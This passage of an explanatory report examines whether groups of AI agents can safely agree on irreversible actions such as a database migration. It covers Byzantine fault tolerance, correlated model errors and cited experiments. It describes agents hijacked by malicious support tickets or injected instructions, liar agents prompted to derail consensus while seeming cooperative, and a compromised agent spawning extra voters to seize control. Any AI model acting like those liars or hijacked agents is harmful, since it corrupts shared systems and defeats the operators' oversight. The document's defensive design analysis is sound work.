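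Setting a model's "temperature" to zero turns off its deliberate randomness, but that doesn't solve this. The model then always picks the highest-scoring next token, or piece of text, yet the same prompt can still produce different answers. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces this mainly to how busy the server is. A server processes requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and therefore the rounding. When two tokens score almost equally, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains, and the answers may diverge completely from there. According to *GYROval* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab got 80 different answers from 1,000 runs of one model at temperature zero. With code that made the calculation independent of batch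 size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

Such code is available but slower. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for the deterministic mode of SGLang, a program for running language models. Identical answers would also require identical models, prompts and tool results. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and type of processors can matter as well. Agents that met all these conditions would repeat each other's mistakes. Castro and Liskov warn that their protocol cannot mask an error that every node makes at the same time, and suggest running different software on different nodes.

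*Post-Deterministic Distributed Systems* (2026) notes that two agents may propose different actions that are both safe. It argues that designers who treat agents as traditional nodes must either reduce each agent to a rigid script or bypass the safeguards. A better option is to let only the proposal vary, as Castro and Liskov did with clocks. The leader's model writes the migration script once, and its harness puts the exact text into the request. The agents then vote on the digest of that text rather than having their own models rewrite it.

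The other agents' models can review the script before voting. Their verdicts are not deterministic, but this does not endanger safety, because an agent that rejects a script only withholds its vote. Mistaken rejections can harm liveness, since two in a group of four can block a good proposal. Each harness must also store its vote. Otherwise, if it restarted and ran the model again, it might vote for a different request under the same sequence number, and an honest agent would equivocate. Once a certificate exists, the harness should follow the protocol without consulting the model, because another agent may already have acted on the request.

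*LogAct* (Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Meta that also records actions before carrying them out. An agent writes each intended action to a shared log, separate voters approve or reject it, and another component executes the approved actions. In a test on AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents, a rule-based voter combined with a language model stopped every unwanted action by the tested model, while the agent's success on legitimate tasks fell by only 3%. LogAct mainly protects a single agent. Its voters judge whether an action is allowed, whereas PBFT's votes settle only which request comes next, so a group that wants both kinds of protection has to add its own review of actions.

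Agents can still carry out a recorded action too many times. In PBFT, each node has its own copy of the service, so all four can safely execute every request. Agents usually act on something outside themselves, which, as Balakrishnan and colleagues point out, makes ordinary state machine replication hard to apply to them. All the agents can safely act on a decision to write future records in the new layout, because each changes only its own behaviour. But if four agents each run an agreed script on a shared database, the script runs four times. Either one agent should run it while the others check the result in the database, or its author must write it so that running it again changes nothing.

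## Would a fourth AI agent supply the missing vote?

A fourth agent, D, would give the group the 3f + 1 nodes it needs to tolerate one faulty agent (f = 1), so it could run PBFT with a quorum of three. Starting D takes a few minutes and adds one more model's fees. But PBFT still assumes that no more than one agent is faulty at a time, and whether that is true depends on what the four agents have in common.

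Suppose the operator creates D by copying C, with the same model, prompt and access to support tickets. A malicious ticket that takes over C then takes over D as well. In a group of four, two quorums of three may overlap in only two agents, which here can be C and D. They send A signed votes for "migrate" and B signed votes for "hold". Counting A's and B's own votes, each decision has three, so A migrates while B holds. The original three agents could not have split this way, because their quorum was unanimous. Sharing a model provider also endangers liveness, because an outage that stops both C and D leaves A and B unable to form a quorum.

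Agents can also fail together while following the protocol. For example, they may all review a bad script and vote to approve it. A shared error is a mistake that several agents make because of a common cause, such as running on the same model or reading the same misleading document.

### How a shared cause limits a vote

Suppose A, B and C each judge whether a migration is safe, and each is wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is wrong when exactly two of them err or all three do:

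3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725

Three agents deciding by majority vote are wrong 0.725% of the time, about a seventh of one agent's error rate. Four agents that require three votes decide wrongly only 0.048% of the time, but they split two against two in 1.35% of cases and decide nothing.

Now suppose that 2% of the time, something such as an outdated status page misleads every agent at once. Each agent still errs 5% of the time overall, but only the remaining errors are independent.

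| Agents | Votes required | Wrong decisions, independent errors | Wrong decisions, 2% shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 2 | 0.725% | 2.27% |
| 4 | 3 | 0.048% | 2.01% |
| 7 | 5 | 0.0006% | 2.00% |

If the agents' errors are independent, adding a fourth agent makes wrong decisions 15 times less frequent. If some errors have a shared cause, it lowers the rate of wrong decisions by about a quarter of a percentage point. Adding more agents cannot bring that rate below 2%, because in 2% of cases the shared cause makes all of them vote the same wrong way.

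### Programs written separately that failed together

Software engineers faced this problem before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority output. The Airbus A310 used a related scheme, with two separately written programs controlling its slats and flaps. The argument for the technique relied on the assumption that programs written independently would also fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

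Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program for a simple anti-missile system, which reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, and then ran on a million more. Every test required 241 results, and a program failed the test if it crashed or if any result differed from that of a reference program, which had itself been through several million tests.

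Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But on 1,255 tests, at least two programs failed together. Based on the test statistic Knight and Leveson report, independent failures would have coincided on only about 126 tests. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Using two universities did not prevent this, since every common fault they had analysed involved programs from both. For example, four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give different results when a computer rounds. About half of the faults involved two or more programs.

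Knight and Leveson cautioned that the result might not extend to other applications. They also wrote that it did not mean N-version programming was useless, only that it was less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts. Some proponents of the technique attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misstating what it had done.

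In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 configurations, 48 of which produced a program that passed the 200 initial tests. In a million further tests, at least two programs failed together 429 times, against 115 expected. To find the smallest circle enclosing three points, most of the faulty programs used the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger. This shortcut appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agent systems.

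Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs, and majority voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 per million tests to 131. In 68% of the groups, the vote was never wrong. The other groups averaged about 416 failures, roughly as many as a typical faulty program had on its own, presumably because two of their three members had made the same mistake.

### How often language models share mistakes

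Another copy of the same model is the easiest fourth agent to add and probably the least useful. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) points out that when one model answers the same question many times, it can choose the same plausible wrong option every time.

Different models also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company did so somewhat more often, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time.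 A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

When the choice is only yes or no, as with approving a script, agents that err on the same case give the same wrong answer, so the risk depends on how often their errors coincide. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time on a set of 400 pairs, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means no relation and 1 means they always err on the same cases. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

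A standard formula converts such a correlation into an equivalent number of independent judges:

effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. The formula gives 1.41 for the three models. A fourth judge with the same correlation would raise this only to 1.49, and adding more such judges could never raise it above 1/ρ, or about 1.8. The formula describes how precisely a panel measures an average, and Hossain and colleagues warn that it does not predict the accuracy of a majority vote.

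*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured that accuracy directly. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Together they were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Independent errors would have produced a majority accuracy of about 94%, and more elaborate ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to that figure. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The test counted as correct whichever answer most of 100 people had chosen. Those people were divided on many items, so some of the models' errors may have been defensible readings.

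Forecasts show a similar pattern. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found an average error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events, compared with a typical 0.1–0.3 among human forecasters. Part of the 0.77 arises because a surprising outcome makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

### Three agents that settle prediction markets

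A prediction market lets people bet on events, and someone must then determine what happened so that the winners can collect. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (2026) gave this job to three agents, which answered 1,189 yes-or-no questions from the Kalshi exchange. One agent used DeepSeek V3, another used Llama-3.3-70B, and the third used an OpenAI model, which the thesis calls GPT-5 Nano in its text and GPT-4o in its tables. All three received the same retrieved documents for each question.

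| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One model alone | 81.24–82.42% |
| Majority vote | 82.93% |
| Vote weighted by the agents' stated confidence | 83.43% |
| Vote after deliberation | 76.11% |

The majority vote beat the best single model by six questions. If the models' errors had been independent, the vote would have scored about 91%, but the error correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.53 to 0.69.

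All three agents gave the same answer to 978 questions, and about 114 of those answers were wrong. If the errors had been independent, there would have been about seven such cases. A fourth agent could not have prevented these errors, because three wrong votes are already a quorum in a group of four. In another 89 cases, two wrong agents outvoted a correct one. A correct fourth vote would have produced a tie in those cases, which is safer than a wrong decision but leaves the group undecided.

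Some of these errors came from the shared documents. One question was whether the actor Glen Powell would host *Saturday Night Live* in a particular season. None of the ten retrieved articles mentioned Powell as a host, so all three agents wrongly answered no.

In the deliberation test, each agent read the others' reasoning and could change its answer before the final vote. That vote was right on about 80 fewer questions than the simple majority vote. The thesis reports only 88 changed answers, 45 for the worse and 43 for the better, so Kota's explanation, that confident, mistaken agents persuaded correct ones, is unlikely to account for most of the loss. Most of it must have occurred before the agents saw one another's answers, perhaps because the two tests used different prompts. Deliberation brought no clear benefit, but the study is only weak evidence that it does harm.

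Agreement among the agents still helped predict whether an answer was right. Unanimous answers were right 88.34% of the time, compared with 57.82% for split votes. When the agents were unanimous and their average stated confidence was high, which happened on nearly half of the questions, they were right 97.87% of the time. Disagreement is therefore a useful sign that a group should stop and get help, though agreement does not prove that the group is right.

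### Honest agents that approve a bad action

*The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) gives a theory of this kind of failure. In the paper's example, an operator proposes to give a service account write access to a live system. Several agents check the request against the same evidence, sign their votes, reply on time and never equivocate. They are all honest in the sense that they follow the protocol, but a quorum still approves the change, which breaks a security rule.

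The theory uses two limits in addition to f. The first, e, is the maximum number of honest agents that may approve the same invalid action. The second, u, is the maximum number of honest agents that may fail to approve a valid action because they wrongly reject it, abstain or answer too late. A quorum of q votes must then meet three conditions.

- *Correct approvals*: q > f + e. Liars and mistaken agents together cannot approve an invalid action.
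- *Agreement*: 2q − n > f. This is the overlap that PBFT already requires.
- *Liveness*: q ≤ n − f − u. The remaining agents can approve a valid action without help from the liars.

Four agents, at most one of which lies, meet the agreement condition with a quorum of three. Correct approvals require 3 > 1 + e, so e can be at most 1. Liveness requires 3 ≤ 4 − 1 − u, so u must be 0.

A liar therefore needs the votes of two mistaken agents to get a bad migration approved. If the liar withholds its vote, a good migration needs approval from all three other agents, so one wrong rejection blocks it. To tolerate both one liar and one wrong rejection, a group needs n > 3f + 2u with f = 1 and u = 1, which means six agents and a quorum of four.

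Four copies of one model fare badly under these conditions. If some input misleads every copy, e is 3 even when one of the four is a liar, so a correct approval would require more than four votes from four agents. He and Yu also prove that when a cause misleads enough copies to fill a quorum, the risk of a bad approval is at least the probability of that cause, as in the arithmetic above. Adding copies does not lower this minimum.

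Their most general theorem is that no protocol can guarantee correct approvals if it relies only on signs of agreement, such as signatures and vote counts. A, B and D could sign identical approvals for a migration whether or not the backup exists. The protocol would receive the same messages in both cases, so it would have to make the same decision. A protocol that approves the migration when the backup exists will therefore also approve it when the backup is missing and the data will be lost.

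A guarantee therefore needs something more than votes, such as a fixed test of whether the action is valid, a trusted verifier, independent evidence, or a justified limit on how many agents err together. Recording the votes more securely does not provide that guarantee. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* that a blockchain can preserve a tamper-evident record of what agents did but cannot determine whether a model's reasoning was correct.

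### Which differences between agents help

Choosing a fourth model from another company does little by itself to reduce shared errors. Among the leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested, errors were about as correlated between companies (0.42) as within one (0.40). The correlation was only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open-weight models, which anyone can download. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.88 to 3.83 and the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. But three of the leading models reached 93.3% on their own. The small models were right only 66% of the time, and in a group of four, an agent that weak would reject many good migrations. Those rejections may be tolerable while the other three agents work properly, but they halt the group whenever one of the three fails.

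Giving the agents different evidence may matter more than using different models. He and Yu warn that a single corrupted source or faulty tool can make otherwise different agents fail together. In the database example, A could read the backup system's log, B could list the stored files, C could compare their checksums, and D could restore the backup to an empty machine and count the rows. An outdated status page would then mislead at most the agent that reads it. Separate inputs also limit attacks, because a malicious support ticket can directly take over only the agents that read it.

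D does not need a language model for this job. An ordinary program that attempts the restoration is unlikely to share a model's misconceptions, and it tests the fact instead of judging reports about it. But it can check only what its programmer thought to include. A specification can also be a common cause of failure. In the repeated missile experiment, Ron and colleagues traced some of the failures to an ambiguous rule about angles.

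D should run on a different server from the other agents, with a different model provider and its own credentials, to protect against crashes and break-ins. No single outage or stolen password should affect two agents. Two providers are not enough for four agents, because at least one provider would serve two or more of them.

He and Yu propose estimating e and u by giving the actual group tasks with known answers, including some with poisoned documents and injected instructions. A list of the models in the group is not enough to determine either value. They would repeat the tests at least every 30 days and after any change to a model, prompt or tool, since a provider's unannounced update can alter several agents at once. They have not run such a study, and their worked example uses invented numbers. Rare shared errors are hard to rule out by testing, since a group that makes none in 300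 tests could still have a shared error rate of 1%.

### Who must control the fourth agent

A fourth vote adds protection only if whoever controls it controls none of the others. If three companies share the database and run A, B and C respectively, and A's company also runs D, that company has two of the four votes. If it is dishonest, the group has two faulty agents and the guarantee for f = 1 no longer applies. D needs a separate owner who chooses its model and prompt, holds its signing key and pays for its server. That owner could also cast the fourth vote personally instead of running an agent.

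If one company runs all four agents, an administrator who can edit every prompt or read every key can produce any decision. An attacker who steals that administrator's account can do the same. The group can then protect the company only against faults that stay within one agent, such as C reporting a complete backup when its tool output was truncated. Dividing the keys and permissions among several administrators reduces this risk if none of them can override the others.

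The agents must not be able to create voters. Many agent systems let one agent start others to help with a task. If A can start D and register its key, an attacker who takes over A gains a second vote, and can gain a third by starting another agent. The danger is greater in the open networks that Zhu and colleagues describe, where agents with different owners join and leave freely and have no common system for checking identities. For PBFT, the operators must fix the list of voters and their public keys in advance, and no single agent or owner should be able to change that list.

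## Can language-model agents reach agreement by discussion?

Language-model agents often reach agreement by discussion, but they are not guaranteed to, even in a group large enough to tolerate one that lies. Having 3f + 1 nodes guarantees agreement despite f faulty ones only if the nodes run a suitable protocol, which agents that merely debate do not. The impossibility result for three nodes still applies to language-model agents, because its proof covers any program, including one that contains a language model.

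### Votes in code and votes in conversation

Suppose the harnesses of four agents run PBFT. Each model reads the migration script and answers "approve" or "reject" once, and its harness carries out the rest of the protocol. In a discussion, the model itself reads the other agents' messages, judges whether the group has agreed, and may change its position when the next message arrives.

Even a single model may give different answers to the same question. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) asked each model to make the same decision in a strategic game five times. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the same choice all five times in 92.7% of scenarios, but GPT-5 did so in only 61.4%.

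The majority can also change during discussion. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes three agents that answer a maths problem with 17, 17 and 13. After they read one another's reasoning, the first agent switches to 13, so the majority answer becomes 13, which is correct. The change is an improvement here, but in the database example, A and B might agree to migrate, and A might migrate just before C persuades B not to.

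Ruan and colleagues therefore built Aegean, in which ordinary code counts the agents' answers and can require an answer to keep its support before accepting it. Aegean tolerates agents that stop responding, but not agents that lie. It can also issue a second, different answer if it is at least as good as the first. That rule would not protect the database, because an agent that has already migrated cannot use a better answer.

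### A number game without liars

Berdoz and colleagues directly tested whether agents can reach agreement by discussion. Each honest agent starts with a random whole number from 0 to 50, and the group must settle on one of these starting numbers. No agent has a reason to prefer any particular number. In each round, every agent sends all the others a number and a short justification, then votes to stop or continue. The game ends when at least two thirds of all agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds without agreement. A run reaches valid consensus if all honest agents end with the same number and at least one of them started with it.

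The agents ran on Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B, two small open-weight models, in groups of 4, 8 or 16. Of 600 runs with no liar, only 41.6% ended in valid consensus.

| Runs without liars | Valid consensus |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.4% |
| Groups of 4, both models | 46.6% |
| Groups of 16, both models | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-14B, warned that liars may be present | 59.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, told that every agent is honest | 75.4% |

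The warning also roughly doubled the time the agents needed to agree. Telling agents to distrust one another may therefore reduce liveness even when none of them is lying.

A few lines of code would solve this version of the game. Each agent sends its starting number once, and all of them adopt the lowest. With no liars and no lost messages, that rule always produces valid consensus after one round. The models had to negotiate a rule and follow it at the same time, and they often failed.

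### What one to four liars did

Berdoz and colleagues then grouped eight honest Qwen3-14B agents with one to four liars, which were prompted to prevent agreement while appearing cooperative. The researchers ran each combination 25 times. Even one liar sharply reduced the success rate, mostly by causing timeouts.

The stopping rule probably accounts for some of the timeouts. It requires two thirds of the agents to vote to stop, which means eight votes in a group of 11 with three liars or a group of 12 with four. If the liars never vote to stop, all eight honest agents must do so in the same round. The prompts may also have contributed. One said that the honest agents could win only if all agents proposed the same value, which a single liar can prevent, although another said that liars might never agree.

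These liars were much weaker than those in the impossibility proofs. They could not equivocate, block messages or impersonate other agents, so every honest agent saw the same list of numbers. If the honest agents' harnesses had all applied one fixed rule to that list, such as taking the median, those agents would have agreed after one round, however many liars there were, although the agreed number might have come from a liar. The failures therefore came from how the models negotiated, not from the one-third limit.

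In a group of three, the same stopping rule would also endanger safety, because two votes meet the two-thirds threshold. A liar and one honest agent could end the discussion while the other honest agent still held a different value.

Under the 3f + 1 rule, a group of four can tolerate one liar, but discussion can also fail in a group of that size. In *Persuasion from Within*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a model to disrupt a similar number game. The model cut the rate of agreement among three honest Qwen3.5-9B agents from 46% to 14%.

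### Stronger models and easier agreement

When every agent is honest, stronger models agree much more reliably. In *AgentsNet* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025), groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents had to settle on either 0 or 1, with each agent able to talk only to its neighbours in a network. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in every run, while Llama 4 Scout succeeded in 67%. The stalls Berdoz and colleagues observed may therefore be largely a weakness of small models. However, this task was easier than the number game because it had only two options and the agents had no starting values to defend. It is also closer to a choice between "migrate" and "hold".

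Agents that agree easily can agree on a wrong answer. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) gave agents the answers that people had held before discussing a logic puzzle in groups, then let the agents discuss it. Depending on the comparison, the agent groups reached full agreement 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the human groups. When Shao changed the puzzle so that the models could not rely on a memorised answer, groups of agents in reasoning mode agreed almost unanimously, mostly on wrong answers.

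A liar can exploit this readiness to agree. In *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) ran debates among three agents, and in some debates one agent was prompted to argue confidently for a wrong answer. They counted how often at least one honest agent ended with a wrong answer on hard maths problems that all the honest agents had initially solved. For copies of Llama-3.1-70B, this happened on 13.6% of the problems without a liar and on 30.8% with one. For GPT-4.1, the liar made almost no difference (8.7% without and 9.1% with).

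Replacing one of the two honest Llama agents with gpt-oss-120b, a model from another company, cut the 30.8% to 6.1%. This supports mixing models, but gpt-oss-120b may simply be better at maths than the agent it replaced.

Agents may also detect a liar but respond differently from one another. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) used a game in which players announce a plan and then choose to hunt a stag or a hare. Hunting the stag gives a high payoff, but only if everyone does it, while hunting a hare always gives a small one. The liar announced "stag" every time and hunted a hare. In groups of four, the honest agents chose the stag 98% of the time in the first round but only 43% in the second. Their written reasoning showed that they had noticed the betrayal. The group could never succeed, because one defector was enough to spoil the hunt.

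El Mir and colleagues also tested groups of three agents: Mixtral, Qwen and Llama. After the first betrayal, Mixtral switched permanently to hares in all 14 trials in which it was honest, while Qwen never did so in its 13. So two honest agents with the same evidence about the liar could settle on opposite actions. In the game they lose points for this, but agents that responded so differently while administering a database could corrupt it.

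### Correct answers with six "malicious" agents out of seven

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports correct outcomes in groups of seven agents, six of them malicious. This seems to contradict the one-third limit, since the 3f + 1 rule allows only two malicious agents in a group of seven. The agents answered school maths problems and questions that test whether a model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

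One method gives each answer a confidence score. An agent adopts a neighbour's answer if it has a higher score than the agent's own, and the group then chooses the answer with the highest average score. In the most successful version, the score comes from a small classifier trained to predict from the model's internal activations whether an answer is correct. When all seven agents could communicate directly, the share with a correct answer rose from one in seven to 100%.

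The malicious agents were weaker models, such as GPT-3.5-turbo, rather than actual attackers, while the honest agent ran a stronger model, such as GPT-4o-mini. Zheng and colleagues chose ten questions per task that stronger models usually got right and weaker models often got wrong. In a preliminary maths test with all seven agents connected, 63% of the initial answers were correct. If six of the seven agents had been giving wrong answers, that figure could not have exceeded 14%.

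The tasks also had answers that an agent could recognise as right without counting votes. A capable agent can check a sum by itself and ignore six other agents that got it wrong. But if the agents must choose between "migrate" and "hold", and either works as long as everyone chooses it, an agent cannot check by itself which one the others will choose. A may have good reasons for one and B equally good reasons for the other.

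The result did not test agreement either, because a group with six malicious agents out of seven has only one honest node. Under the theorem, a group with too many faulty nodes cannot *guarantee* agreement and validity against every possible liar. Success against six weak models on selected questions does not contradict the theorem.

In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested the method against agents that lie about their confidence. Each group of seven had four strong agents, two weak ones and one liar that gave poor answers and always reported full confidence. On problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the share of agents with a correct answer fell from 61.9% to zero when all the agents were connected. Scores taken from internal activations would prevent this only if the liar supplied genuine activations.

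### Removing suspicious messages

A harness can also filter what the model reads. Anand and Pappas tried this in a version of the number game with 15 honest agents running Llama-3.2-3B, an even smaller model than those Berdoz and colleagues used. A run succeeded if all honest agents ended with the same number, whatever it was. Without a filter, groups often failed even with far fewer liars than the 3f + 1 limit allows. In one set of ten runs with two liars, only one run succeeded.

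The filter sorts the proposed numbers and removes the f lowest and f highest before the model chooses its next one. With f set to the true number of liars, the rate of agreement rose to about 100%. When there were no liars, all ten runs succeeded with f set to six, compared with six of ten without the filter, presumably because the models had fewer numbers to choose from.

Filtering kept working when liars made up more than a third of the group, but this does not refute the theorem. The liars were prompted to push towards the ends of the range, and the filter removes the numbers at the ends. Anand and Pappas note that a cleverer liar could evade the filter by proposing numbers within the honest agents' range.

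Written answers have no lowest or highest value, so Lee and colleagues filter them by quality. Each agent uses its own model to score its answer and every answer it receives. Among the answers that scored below its own, it discards up to F of the lowest, where F is the number of unreliable neighbours it expects. It then reads the remaining answers and revises its own. Agents ignore the confidence that senders claim, so a liar gains nothing by claiming to be confident.

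This worked much better than relying on reported confidence. In the AIME test, when all agents were connected, the majority of honest agents was right on 76.7% of problems, compared with none under the method of Zheng and colleagues. Another test used GPT-5.6-sol, a far more capable model, for four honest agents facing three liars on a different mathematics competition. The honest agents' final accuracy was 93%, compared with 10% when they relied on reported confidence. But all four had solved every problem before the discussion began, so the discussion lowered their accuracy.

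### The same filters in a group of three

The number filter cannot protect three agents when one of them lies by sending different numbers to the other two. Suppose A holds 10, B holds 40, and C sends 0 to A and 50 to B. A and B each count their own number and remove the lowest and highest of the three, so A keeps 10 and B keeps 40.

| Group | A sees | A keeps | B sees | B keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
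| A, B and the liar C | 0, 10, 40 | 10 | 10, 40, 50 | 40 |
| The same, plus an honest D holding 20 | 0, 10, 20, 40 | 10, 20 | 10, 20, 40, 50 | 20, 40 |

In the group of three, A and B each keep only their own number, so C can prevent them from ever agreeing by repeating its messages. In the group of four, A and B each have an honest number besides their own. If they move to the average of the numbers they kept, A goes to 15 and B to 30, which halves the gap between them. If C had to send the same number to both, A and B would see the same list even in a group of three and would keep the same middle value.

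For a choice between two actions, the filter is a majority vote. If "hold" is 0 and "migrate" is 1, the middle of three values is the majority's choice, and equivocation defeats a majority vote among three nodes. Anand and Pappas also use another filter for networks in which agents receive values only from their neighbours. It needs at least three incoming values to tolerate one liar, but an agent in a group of three has only two neighbours.

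The quality filter can run with three agents. Lee and colleagues require a network in which discarding F answers does not cut any agent off, and three fully connected agents satisfy this for F = 1. The filter guarantees that any answer an agent keeps scored at least as high, in that agent's own judgement, as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. This is weaker than consensus, because A and B can still finish with different answers. For example, C could send A a convincing case for migrating and B a convincing case for holding. On a maths problem, A and B may still both arrive at the correct solution, but a choice between two workable actions has no single correct answer for them both to reach. Lee and colleagues tested only groups of seven and nine, and they warn that an overconfident agent may discard correct answers.

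DecentLLMs, the system in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025), relies less on discussion. Some agents write answers independently, and others score them. Code then combines the scores for each answer using the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the scores. A few extreme scores cannot move this point far. The system requires signatures, known limits on message delay and a broadcast protocol that stops agents from sending conflicting versions of a message.

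In a test on one question, DecentLLMs chose a correct answer when eight honest evaluators were joined by up to six dishonest ones, but chose a dishonest agent's answer when they were joined by seven. Jo and Park state that the number of dishonest evaluators must be less than ⌊(n − 1)/2⌋, where n is the total number of evaluators. Under this limit, a group of three can't tolerate any dishonest evaluators, and at least five evaluators are needed to tolerate one.

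### Three current agents

None of these experiments tested three current models on an irreversible choice where one of them could lie and tell the other two different things. Most used small or older models, and many used groups of seven or more, so their success rates are poor estimates for A, B and C. Stronger models already did well on a similar choice in 2025, so three honest agents running current models would probably agree on "migrate" or "hold" far more than 41.6% of the time. The results with GPT-4.1 suggest that better models may also be harder to talk out of a correct answer.

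Better reasoning cannot remove the one-third limit, because no model can tell two situations apart if it receives the same messages in both. The experiments also give no reason to think that a more capable model will notice when the other honest agent has received different messages and reached the opposite conclusion.

Discussion is still useful before a vote. C may find a flaw in the migration script that A and B missed, and A can then write a better one. But the harnesses should then close the discussion, ask each model once for a verdict on the exact script, and count the signed votes in code. With three agents, a harness should migrate only once it has signed approvals from all three, and until then it should write nothing rather than default to holding. If C sends A an approval and B a rejection, A migrates while B waits. Because B has written no old-style records, it can migrate once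 A forwards C's signed approval. However, any agent can leave the group undecided by objecting or not responding.

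## What does a trusted third party change?

A trusted third party can end the deadlock when one of the three agents withholds its approval. Abraham, Dolev and colleagues point out in *Implementing Mediators with Asynchronous Cheap Talk* (2018) that Byzantine agreement "becomes trivial" with a trusted mediator. Each node sends the mediator its starting value, and the mediator sends the majority value back to all nodes.

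In the database example, each agent sends its vote to H. H sends the choice with at least two votes to all three, and every honest agent follows it. A and B cannot decide differently, because they follow the same choice. If both started with "migrate", C's vote cannot change the majority, so validity holds too. The impossibility proof depended on B relying on C's report of what A had said, but with H, no agent reports what another said. C can lie only about its own vote, and it gives that vote to H once.

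The proof fails under the assumption that one participant, H, cannot be faulty. *Reliable Communication in Hybrid Authentication and Trust Models* (Chotkan, Cox and colleagues, 2024) defines trusted nodes as those "assumed to be correct" and places all f faults elsewhere in the network. *Vivisecting the Dissection* (Bessani, Correia and colleagues, 2023) argues that designers must state what they expect of any trusted part of a system, and that trust should rest on independence from the other parts, protection against tampering, and testing. H would therefore need at least a separate account and device that no agent can reach.

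Without a deadline for votes, even a perfect H cannot guarantee both validity and termination. Suppose A votes "migrate", C votes "hold", and H hears nothing from B. If B has crashed, H must eventually answer without its vote. But B may be honest and slow. Validity then requires "migrate" if B's late vote is "migrate" and C is the liar, or "hold" if B's late vote is "hold" and A is the liar. H has the same evidence in all three cases, so it cannot tell whether to wait or which choice to announce. One workable rule is to announce the first choice that gets two votes, or "hold" if neither has two after ten minutes. Late votes may then stop a migration that both honest agents wanted, but they cannot make A and B act differently from each other.

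Operators can give H four different duties: relaying messages, counting votes, settling disputes or approving every action.

### Relaying messages

As a relay, H collects the three votes and sends the complete list to everyone. C can no longer send "migrate" to A and "hold" to B, because both receive the same list from H. Each harness applies the majority rule to that list, so the group tolerates one Byzantine agent. H does not have to judge whether to migrate. If the agents sign their votes, H cannot invent or alter a vote, but it could still leave one out or send different lists to different agents.

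H must send every vote to every agent, because a relay that only delivers private messages does not prevent equivocation. Chotkan and colleagues' work on networks with trusted nodes illustrates this. They start from an established protocol for networks in which some nodes can communicate only through others. Without signatures, a node accepts an indirect message once it has arrived by f + 1 routes with no intermediate node in common. Chotkan and colleagues remove trusted nodes from each route before comparing them. If A's message reaches B only through H, the remaining route is empty, and B accepts the message as if it had come directly from A. Three agents linked only through H can therefore communicate reliably. But C can still give H one message for A and a different one for B, and H will deliver both correctly.

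H should also collect all the votes before forwarding any, so that the agents don't copy one another. In a similar example from Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner, two strangers want to reveal their identities at the same moment, so a third party collects both digital identity cards before passing either on.

### Counting votes

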